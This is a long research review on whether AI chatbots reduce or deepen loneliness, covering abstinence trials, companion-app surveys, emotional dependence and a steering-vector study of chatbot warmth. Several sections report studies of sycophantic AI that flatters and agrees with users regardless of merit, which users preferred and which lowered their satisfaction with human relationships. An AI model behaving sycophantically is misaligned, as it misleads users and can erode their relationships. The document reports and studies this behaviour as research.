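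Besides the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw others in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and felt more supported (by 0.10 SD) than the control group, who gave it up for one day. In daily reports, they also interacted with more people, and this difference grew over time. The difference in time spent socialising grew too, but its average over the whole period was not statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or time spent working.

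At the end, the team asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, as many described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed experiences. In 19% of the answers, people said they sought more interaction, for example by spending longer in conversations. Only 8% mentioned turning to a person for something they would have asked an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Others said they spent less time on their devices or felt more present when talking to people.

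Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, loneliness was still 0.16 SD lower in the group that had given it up for longer. That is like moving from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 44th. This result doesn't show that the benefit had grown, because fewer people answered this survey and both estimates are uncertain. The two-week group also said they were now using AI less than the control group, although their ChatGPT records did not clearly confirm this.

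People who had used ChatGPT for more months or years gained most from stopping, but those who spent longest on it each day did not. This suggests that AI gradually changes people's habits, including whom they ask for help, rather than displacing contact mainly by using up time. These participants rarely used ChatGPT for company, so it had probably not been reducing the loneliness that prompts people to seek others out.

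### How far to trust the result

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. Someone who has gone ten days without ChatGPT, and has to report every day how many people they have seen, could guess what the researchers expect. They might then exaggerate the number or make an effort to see more people. The researchers gave the control group a one-day break partly to reduce this problem, but a one-day break makes the expected result much less obvious than a fortnight's break does.

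Only 74% of the control group, whose members earned much less for abstaining, finished, compared with 86% of the two-week group. If those who left the control group mostly had busy social lives, the people who stayed would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would seem more helpful than it was. If the loneliest people left, it would seem less helpful than it was. The results were similar when the team adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments account only for differences that researchers have measured. By the follow-up, 442 of the original 625 people remained.

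Of the people who finished the two weeks, 19% had used AI at some point when they were supposed to abstain, which probably made the effect look smaller.

Everyone in the experiment had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. A woman who relies on ChatGPT for comfort every night might have refused, so the findings may not apply to her. A paid break is also different from living without AI, because a man who enjoys phoning his brother for advice for two weeks might find it a chore by the third month.

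### Adding conversations instead of removing them

For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Compared with the control group, the AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call anybody.

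This result is worse for chatbots than those of the smaller trials, in which users ended up about as lonely as people who wrote a journal or, in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, played word games. The comparison groups may explain part of the difference, because journals and word games are also solitary daily tasks, and the French control group had no such task. Some of the harm may therefore come from thinking about one's problems alone every day, which people might also do in a journal. A sample this large can also reveal effects too small for most people to notice.

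Among people who have chosen an AI companion, the evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with others in person. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average was about 0.15 standard deviations below average in time with people. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people, but they measured that time only at the second survey. The same pattern could appear if users had turned to chatbots because they already had less company, for example after friends moved away.

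### The support people want from friends

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 people, on whether AI changes how people value human contact. The studies focused on sycophancy, a model's habit of affirming users' views whether or not those views merit it. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to agree with users and support them, and compared it with a neutral version that offered several perspectives. They used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

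They first asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. Participants valued understanding and care (by 0.77 SD) and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64 SD) much more from a person than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from either.

In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions. Participants rated the sycophantic version 0.54 SD higher for understanding and care and 0.73 SD higher for recognising their strengths, which are things people want from friends. They rated it no better for practical advice.

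In the third study, 592 participants each named a person they would normally confide in, discussed a problem with one of the versions, and then imagined discussing it with that person. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 SD) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

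Someone who feels they have already talked enough about a problem may not raise it over dinner, so chatbot use could replace some conversations with other people. But the study measured only expectations, so it doesn't show whether people avoided these conversations or found them harder.

### Three weeks of agreement

In the fourth and longest study, 1,364 American adults either were assigned no AI or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one or a challenging one that questioned their views. The researchers chose topics on which easy agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

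The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference (0.20 SD) means that a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent with other people.

The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so friends and relatives had apparently not become worse listeners. But the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by their AI than by people, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people come to judge their relationships against the AI. The sycophantic group also became nearly as inclined to ask their AI for personal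 advice as to ask close friends and family.

The result on satisfaction is less secure than the one on advice, because the researchers had classed satisfaction as exploratory and found no significant effect on three of their four main outcomes. The sycophantic version's advice was more self-focused, so people who followed it may have strained some of their relationships. But in a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more.

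Someone whose partner dismisses every worry may be right to feel less satisfied with the relationship and expect more from it after a good conversation, even with a chatbot. But an AI that affirms everyone is a poor standard for judging a friend who disagrees for a good reason.

Many people still prefer the sycophantic version. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to offer an agreeable AI even if it makes human company less satisfying.

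### Why the experiments differ on time with others

Experimental results seem mixed on whether AI use reduces contact with people. People who gave up AI saw others more often, but people who talked to a sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as those who talked to a neutral one.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Contact with people | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI or one day without it | More frequent in person | Less loneliness, more social support |
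| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | More dinners alone | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic AI or neutral AI | No difference in time | Lower satisfaction with social interactions |

The results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Both groups in the last row talked to an AI on the same schedule. If those conversations took time away from friends in both groups, comparing the groups would not reveal it. The study therefore shows that a sycophantic AI displaced no more contact than a neutral one over three weeks, but not how much either displaced. The researchers could not measure this against the participants with no assigned AI, because that group did not take the weekly surveys that tracked social time.

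The two studies also changed AI use by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI for every purpose, including small questions that people might otherwise ask a colleague or a relative. Ibrahim and colleagues added four conversations a week on set topics, which left most of a participant's habits unchanged.

AI may also affect both the amount and the quality of contact. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues examined participants' social lives one week into the break and their loneliness at the end. More satisfying contact accounted for about twice as much of the fall in loneliness as more time socialising did. The measures of satisfaction and loneliness overlap, since people who feel less lonely are likely to report better company, but the result suggests that time spent socialising captures only part of the change. If contact becomes less rewarding, people may eventually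 seek less of it, and three weeks may be too short to observe this.

### Whether saved time goes to people

The opposite hypothesis is that AI helps people finish work sooner, leaving them more time for each other. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a survey of 5,512 Korean workers, found that AI reduced recent users' working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. However, workers took most of this time as leisure on the job. They may have spent some of it chatting with colleagues, but they did not necessarily get home to their families earlier.

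People seem to spend some of the time that AI saves them at home on screens. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, so the researchers used browsing habits from before its release to predict which households would find it useful. They estimate that adopting it raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points, because practical tasks took less effort. Their data do not cover phones or life offline, so the same people may also have seen more of their friends.

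Employers may instead fill the time AI saves with more work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) analysed diaries in which Americans recorded how they spent a day. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly working time rose by about 3.75 hours more in jobs highly exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones, and leisure fell by a similar amount. From 2004 to 2023, greater exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with less leisure away from screens, including socialising. The 3.75-hour difference seems too large for ChatGPT alone to explain, because only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023, according to a McKinsey survey cited in the paper. The diaries also do not record who used it.

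The experiment on giving up AI tests the hypothesis more directly. If AI had been freeing time that participants spent with others, giving it up should have lengthened their working day and reduced their contact with people. Instead, their working time did not change detectably and they saw people more. Some people could still be exceptions to this average, such as a mother who uses AI to finish her paperwork before her children's bedtime.

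### Practising difficult conversations

AI might also improve contact between people by letting them rehearse hard conversations. A woman who dreads telling her brother that she can't lend him more money could first practice with a chatbot playing him. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, in which GPT-4 acts out a conflict using strategies such as proposing a solution, appealing to rules or making threats.

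*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice makes people better at comforting others. In the study, 968 Americans each held three short conversations with AI characters who had troubles such as losing a job or a relative. Between conversations, some received personal feedback from an AI coach, some watched brief instructional videos, some got both, and the rest got neither. Another model scored their messages for habits such as asking questions, acknowledging feelings and not giving unwanted advice.

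The coach raised people's scores by 0.98 SD, the videos by 0.55 SD and the two together by 1.26 SD. These gains are probably not specific to the scoring model, because human judges who compared pairs of conversations usually preferred the higher-scoring one when the difference in scores was large.

Only 2.9% of the people who practiced without feedback improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those with the AI coach. Three four-minute conversations are not much practice, but the difference suggests that people learn from being told what they did wrong, and a companion that approves of everything they say is unlikely to tell them.

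Participants also judged their own skill badly. After their conversations, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model's ratings supported this in only 9% of cases. Users' reports that a chatbot has improved their relationships therefore call for some caution. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that the confidence people gained from chatbots often carried over to their dealings with others. One 50-year-old woman credited Replika with helping her respect herself, which she had long struggled to do in her romantic relationship. She can judge changes in her self-respect more reliably than whether she has become easier to talk to. About a third of the users in that study also described negative effects, such as shame about their relationship with an AI.

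Kumar and colleagues tested people's skills only on simulated partners, so it is unclear whether participants' friends would have felt more understood. The woman's brother has his own memories of past loans and may not react as the chatbot did. Practice could give her the courage to ring him, or it could leave her feeling that she had already dealt with the matter, as some people felt after talking to the sycophantic AI.

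*VChatter* (2025) gives some reason for concern. It describes a program that lets socially anxious people practise with talking characters. The program is based on exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear. Users found it safer than real situations and came to prefer it. That preference may help someone begin treatment, but the treatment is meant to make talking to people easier.

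## Which users gain and which do worse

Rehearsing a hard conversation with a chatbot helps only people who have someone to talk to afterwards, so those with family and close friends have more opportunities to benefit. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people who prepared with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than people who used the AI for something unrelated. People who have nobody can't use a chatbot in this way, but its company may be worth more to them because they have no other.

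Researchers make two opposing predictions about which users benefit most. The compensation prediction is that people with few social ties gain most, because a chatbot supplies something they lack. The enhancement prediction is that people with many ties gain most, because they add the chatbot to the relationships they already have. It also predicts that isolated people gain least or end up worse off, because they use the chatbot instead of looking for human company.

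Both predictions are consistent with lonely people using chatbots more, so a survey showing that users are lonelier than other people doesn't support one over the other. A proper test has to compare the effects of chatbots on people with few social ties and people with many.

### The case for enhancement

SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) recounts a precedent for the enhancement prediction from research on the early internet. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. When the team followed up with the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little. Kraut's team called this a "rich-get-richer" model.

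Three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, extend the idea to chatbots in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026). According to SmarterArticles' summary, they argue that people with strong family ties and friendships use AI companions as a supplement, for example to manage stress until a friend is free. People who are isolated or have little access to mental health care are more likely to use them as a replacement. Those who do so get less practice at dealing with people and gradually lose the skill, which makes it harder to find human company later.

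The three researchers also borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. They consider regulation the most pressing gap. A friend who notices that someone has stopped going out could be another layer of protection, but isolated people often lack such a friend.

Their paper organises existing evidence into a framework and contains no new trial. The comparison with the early internet is also imperfect, because people in 1990s chat rooms were talking to other people. SmarterArticles argues that this difference makes chatbots worse for isolated users, since a chatbot doesn't introduce them to anyone. But it could also make chatbots better for them, because a chatbot is friendly to everyone, while a shy man in a chat room had to win over strangers, which extraverts usually do more easily. Sociable people may therefore not have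 the advantage with chatbots that they had on the early internet.

### What Character.AI users report

Kraut also worked on the most detailed survey of companion app users. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, half of them for more than a year. Of the respondents, 237 also donated their conversations, which contained 464,687 messages.

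The share of users who turned to the app for company depends on the measure. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that just under 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but slightly over half described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". In more than 80% of the donated conversations, users sought emotional or social support.

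The team measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower than other users, after the team adjusted for intensity of use, age, gender, relationship status and time on the app. The gap between single users and those with a partner was about the same (0.47). Wellbeing was also lower among people whose descriptions or donated conversations showed that they used the app for company.

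Zhang and colleagues then looked at whether this gap varied with intensity of use and with disclosure (how comfortable people were telling chatbots personal things). The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows the wellbeing of people who mainly wanted companionship relative to that of other users.

| | Gap at 1 SD below average | Gap at the average | Gap at 1 SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
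| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Disclosure | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

The gap in wellbeing between people who used the app for companionship and those who used it for other purposes, such as entertainment, was widest among intensive users. This was because more intensive use went with higher wellbeing in the second group, while heavy and light companionship users reported almost the same wellbeing. Among people who wanted companionship, disclosure one standard deviation higher went with wellbeing 0.30 lower, while among the others it went with wellbeing 0.08 higher.

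Both patterns depend on the small group of about 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. When the team instead identified companionship users by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, neither pattern was statistically significant.

### Whether friends change the result

The survey also asked how many relatives and friends people could talk to about private matters. People with fewer such confidants had much lower wellbeing and were slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company. But the wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users was about the same whether they had few confidants or many. A statistical comparison favoured, by about 6.5 to 1, a model in which the gap did not vary with the number of confidants.

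This result counts against both predictions. Among people with few confidants, the gap should have narrowed or reversed if chatbots compensated for missing friends, and been widest if isolated users fared worst, as the enhancement prediction implies.

More intensive use went with higher wellbeing, especially among people with smaller social networks. For people whose networks were 1 SD smaller than average, 1 SD more intensive use went with wellbeing 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 higher for people whose networks were 1 SD larger than average. These coefficients contradict Stanford's news article, which describes a link between intensive use and poor wellbeing among people with small networks.

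Zhang and colleagues interpret the same statistic differently. They emphasise that confidants made less difference to wellbeing among intensive users, and suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The data are equally consistent with the compensation view, that intensive use helped people with few friends most. Both interpretations are hard to trust because the measure of intensity includes emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent with them, and people who are generally content may also answer more positively about their chatbot.

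### Why people who confide more may be less happy

People who confide in others usually have better wellbeing, but among people who use Character.AI for companionship, those who confide more in the chatbot tend to have worse wellbeing. A friend who hears about someone's drinking may admit to a similar problem, ask about it again the next week, or insist on a visit to the doctor. Zhang and Zhao suspect that chatbots do less good because they cannot share experiences in return and may respond badly to emotionally charged messages. Companies also design chatbots to keep the conversation going, when sometimes a person would be better off ending it and ringing someone.

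Of the donated conversations in which people disclosed most, 61% concerned emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. A poor reply to someone with suicidal thoughts could do serious harm, and even a kind reply could lead them to delay seeking help.

But the same figures suggest that many of these people were unhappy before they confided in a chatbot. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had started using them when they were lonely or grieving, or after a break-up.

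People who confide most in a chatbot can have lower wellbeing than other users even if the chatbot has no effect on them, because people in distress may confide more. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot for company and it affects none of them. Half are in distress and have a wellbeing score of 3, and the other half score 5. If 80 of the distressed people and 20 of the others confide a great deal, those 100 people average 3.4, while the remaining 100 average 4.6. Even if confiding had raised the first group's scores by half a point, they would still look worse off, with an average of 3.9.

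This explanation also has to account for why, among the other users, those who disclosed more had slightly higher wellbeing. Perhaps people who use a chatbot for fun tell it about ordinary things, while people who use it for company are more likely to already have a serious problem. That is plausible, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot confirm it.

A trial that assigns people to confide or not would avoid the problem. The MIT and OpenAI trial came close to this design, and it found no significant difference in loneliness between people assigned personal topics and people assigned impersonal ones. This is evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot generally makes people lonelier. It is weaker evidence about people in severe distress, who may have been a small part of the sample.

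### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people every four months for a year to try to establish the order of events. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of the four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, for example to discuss life decisions or for companionship.

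Such a design lets researchers compare two women who are equally lonely in January, one of whom talks to chatbots more. If she is the lonelier of the two in May, the difference in chatbot use came before the difference in loneliness. Researchers can also compare two women who use chatbots equally in January and see whether the lonelier one uses them more in May. A statistical model makes both comparisons at once across the whole sample.

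Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question and found that it was linked to chatbot use four months later, and that chatbot use was linked to isolation over the same interval. On their broader measure of social connection, they found only that feeling less connected was linked to later chatbot use.

To check for hidden causes, Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as moving home, becoming a parent or going through a break-up. Hedrih reports that a break-up tended to lower social connection but not to increase chatbot use, so break-ups probably don't explain the link between the two. But a friendship that fades over a year would not appear on a list of events, and it could make someone turn to a chatbot before they feel fully isolated.

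Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and the harmful link appeared on one of the two measures. Researchers need to confirm the link in a study whose measure and analysis they choose in advance.

If the links are causal, lonely people could enter a cycle in which loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to more loneliness. They would then suffer more harm simply because they use chatbots more, even if an hour of use affected everyone equally. The enhancement prediction implies that each hour is also worse for lonely people, but Folk and Dunn's averages do not show whether this is true.

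Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and called the question urgent. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which a starving person should eat if there is nothing else, but which are a poor replacement for better food.

### Evidence for compensation

The clearest support for compensation comes from a survey of older people in China. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for companionship. They measured loneliness with the three-question UCLA scale, and human ties with six questions about contact with family and friends and support from them.

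People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was largest among the least socially connected. Users scored 1.61 points lower for loneliness than non-users at the 25th percentile of connectedness, 1.14 points lower at the median and 0.67 points lower at the 75th percentile. These figures are adjusted for demographic, household, health and digital circumstances.

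The Guangzhou result is more persuasive than another survey of lonely users would be. Lonely people are more likely to seek out chatbots, which normally makes chatbot users look lonelier than everyone else. In Guangzhou the users were less lonely, so that bias cannot explain the result and may have hidden part of a benefit.

Other biases could explain the result. An isolated woman of 75 who tried a chatbot and found it no comfort would probably have stopped using it, and the survey would have counted her as a non-user. Someone who keeps up with new technology at that age may also be unusually active in ways the adjustments missed. The sample was not random, and each person answered only once.

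The size of the difference is another reason to doubt that the chatbot caused all of it. The three-question scale usually runs from 3 to 9, so the average difference of about 1.2 points would be about 20% of its range. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes with a chatbot temporarily lowered scores on the same questions by about 7% of the range.

Chatbots may also look more helpful on this scale than on other measures, because people can count a chatbot as companionship when they answer. Folk and Dunn asked about feeling isolated from other people, which a chatbot cannot directly change. This difference in wording could explain some of the disagreement between their survey and the one in Guangzhou.

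Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, cite a large study of Japanese adults that also supports the compensation hypothesis. People in the study who used AI companions reported higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among very lonely people. But very lonely people may still have many social ties, so the result could hold even if chatbots did little for people who have nobody. Liu and colleagues also note that the lonely people who respond most to a chatbot's support may be most at risk of depending on it.

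Some isolated younger people also report benefits. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty of the students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The study can't show how many would have recovered anyway, and it didn't include students who gave up on Replika in the first month. Still, stopping suicidal thoughts would matter greatly even if it happened rarely.

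The results from Guangzhou and Character.AI may differ partly because Chen and colleagues compared people who used AI for company with people who did not, while Zhang and colleagues compared people who used Character.AI for company with people who used it for other reasons. Age may matter as well. Three-quarters of the Character.AI users were 35 or younger. People that age still have many chances to make friends, more than an older person who has outlived most friends, so they may miss more of those chances if they spend their evenings with a chatbot.

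Chen and colleagues mention a review by Satake and colleagues of research on conversational agents for older adults. The results were encouraging, but the studies varied widely in design. The agents ranged from voice assistants to robots, and some were part of a care home's routine. A lonely resident may enjoy a robot partly because a member of staff brings it round.

### Young people in sixteen countries

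A recent Gallup survey of young people shows that it is hard to tell from averages alone which users benefit. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). The sample was 15,925 people (Век, *Исследование*, 2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and they reported more loneliness than the rest.

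About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship was among those users, at least three-quarters of the users had one. The higher average loneliness among users therefore mostly describes young people who have friends, and it could hide a benefit or a serious harm to the isolated minority.

Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led young people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more closely linked to wellbeing in this survey than online habits were, which makes them plausible explanations. For example, a boy who feels unsafe at home may be lonely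 and may also talk to a chatbot, without either causing the other.

Gault reports that almost half of the Australians with AI friends in the survey rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. Young people who had online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company, perhaps because they lacked friends nearby or were just comfortable with relationships on a screen.

### What a trial among isolated people would have to measure

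None of the trials of regular chatbot use was designed to study isolated people. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Fang, who worked on the MIT and OpenAI trial, has suggested screening for severe loneliness in a follow-up. Researchers should also count people's social ties, since the two predictions are about them.

A trial of isolated people alone could show whether a chatbot helps them. Testing whether they gain more than people with many ties (compensation) or less (enhancement) would require both groups and a much larger sample. A trial of about 800 people, half of whom receive a chatbot, would usually detect an average effect of 0.2 SD. Detecting a 0.2 SD difference in effect between people with few ties and people with many would require about 3,200.

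The trial's comparison groups would matter as much as its size. One group could do an absorbing solitary activity, such as word games, to test whether the chatbot does more than help people pass the time. Another could receive short, regular phone calls from a trained caller, to test whether human contact helps more than the chatbot.

Researchers would need to measure loneliness over at least several months, at times not tied to a chat, and ask separately about company in general and human company. They should also ask whether participants feel they matter to and are useful to anyone, and track their sleep and depression.

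Changes in contact with people are harder to measure in this group. Their contact cannot fall if they already see nobody, so any harm would be friendships they never formed. Suppose a retired man would have become lonely enough by the fourth month to join a choir, but an evening chat makes the loneliness bearable and he stays at home. His own records would show no change, so researchers could detect the loss only by comparing him with similar people who have no chatbot. The trial should therefore record new acquaintances, invitations accepted and groups joined, as well as hours spent with others.

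An average could also hide a few people who get much worse, so researchers would have to follow everyone, including those who stop using the chatbot or drop out of the study. Some participants would probably disclose suicidal thoughts, so trained staff would need to be ready to step in, and the researchers should record how often staff did so. At the end, the researchers should withdraw the chatbot from a random half of its users and see how they manage without it.

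If isolated people with a chatbot became less lonely and made as many new acquaintances as those without one, the chatbot would have helped them with little harm to their social lives. If they became less lonely but made fewer acquaintances, whether the chatbot helped them overall would depend on how likely they were to make friends without it.

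## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means needing it for emotional stability and being distressed when it is unavailable. The clearest test is to take the chatbot away, because a person can use one happily for years without learning whether they could manage without it. Some people have found out when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they were fond of. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires to study dependence, though in one large trial they ended a month of conversations with a goodbye.

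### Attachment, dependence, heavy use and addiction

Suppose a nurse talks to a companion app for three hours of each night shift because the ward is quiet. She is a heavy user, but that describes only how much she uses the app. If she has grown fond of this companion and turns to it after a bad shift, she is also attached to it. She is emotionally dependent if she can't calm down without it and panics when the app is offline. "Addiction" is a clinical word that would fit only if she had also lost control of her use, for example if she repeatedly failed to cut down even though she was losing sleep or risking her job.

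Heavy use, attachment, dependence and harm don't always occur together. Someone may depend on a chatbot they use for only ten minutes a day, and most people are attached to their friends without coming to harm. According to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, people who use a chatbot for similar amounts of time may casually enjoy it, get a little extra reassurance from it or rely on it as a central way of managing their emotions, so the hours alone don't show which of these applies.

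Researchers use questionnaires to measure emotional dependence on chatbots. Liu and colleagues surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for users of companion chatbots, and asked how much they agreed with six statements about dependence.

| What the statement concerns | Statement |
|---|---|
| Distress without the companion | "When I cannot use my AI companion, I feel irritable or anxious" |
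| Failed attempts to stop | Having tried to use it less, without success |
| Use despite harm | Finding use hard to control, even knowing that too much is bad |
| Emotional stability | Feeling a special attachment and increasingly needing the companion to stay stable |
| Priority over people | Sometimes putting the companion before talking to real people |
| Feeling understood | "I feel that my AI companion really understands me as a person" |

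Feeling understood by a chatbot is a poor sign of dependence, because a person can feel understood and still be able to stop using it. Liu and colleagues call their measure non-clinical and set no cutoff score for identifying a problem.

People who saw their companion as more human-like had higher dependence scores (a correlation of 0.56), while lonelier people had only slightly higher scores (0.19). But the human-likeness and dependence scales overlap. The human-likeness questions cover whether the companion grasps subtle meanings and seems truly to care, so anyone who feels understood will tend to score high on both scales.

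Research on attachment to AI has found a similarly weak link with loneliness. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) describes an AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto tested on 1,259 people. Loneliness was associated with using AI in place of people, but not with overall attachment to AI. Someone who is fond of a chatbot is therefore not necessarily lonely.

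Many scales also fail to separate emotional from practical dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* makes this criticism of questionnaires that list symptoms such as craving and withdrawal. A translator who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline would agree that she feels anxious without it, but she misses its help with her work. Lakhan suggests telling the two apart by asking whether an equally capable replacement would do. The translator would happily switch to Gemini, but a man who has talked to the same Replika character every night for two years would probably not feel that a cleverer new character made up for losing it.

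### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. A man who once enjoyed a puzzle game on his commute may still open it every morning after it has started to bore him, and be irritable if his phone battery is dead. In severe cases, such as drug addiction and gambling, people pursue something that harms them and gives them little pleasure. In milder cases, the habit takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

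A gap between liking and wanting isn't a bad sign in itself. The excitement of a new marriage fades, but the couple may be more distressed by separation in their tenth year than in their first. Their attachment is justified if they get something from the marriage, such as understanding and support. A study of dependence on chatbots therefore has to measure what people gain from the conversations as well as how much they like and want them.

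Kirk and colleagues, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured all of these in the British trial, published in December 2025. They also varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, which let them test whether that behaviour caused the attachment.

### Adjusting the chatbot's warmth

The team altered the model's internal calculations to control its relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning warmth, displays of emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. They chose this over instructing the chatbot to act like a friend because users can often talk a chatbot out of its instructions.

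A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer before it produces the next word. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to traits of the reply, such as its warmth. The team trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a colder one. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely.

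The team could also adjust the effect by multiplying the steering vector before adding it. If an activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.6, a setting of +0.5 raises the activation to 2.3, and a setting of −1 lowers it to 1.4. Thousands of activations change this way at once, and the later layers then work from the changed values. The trial used five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1) on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

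This control was hard to override in simulated conversations where users asked the chatbot to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models that relied on written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, the team tested this at stronger settings than the trial used.

The model also flattered and agreed with users more at warmer settings of the dial. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People who talked to warm versions in the trial therefore probably received more agreement as well as more warmth, and either could explain their attachment.

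### A month of conversations

In the main trial, the team randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the five settings and to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

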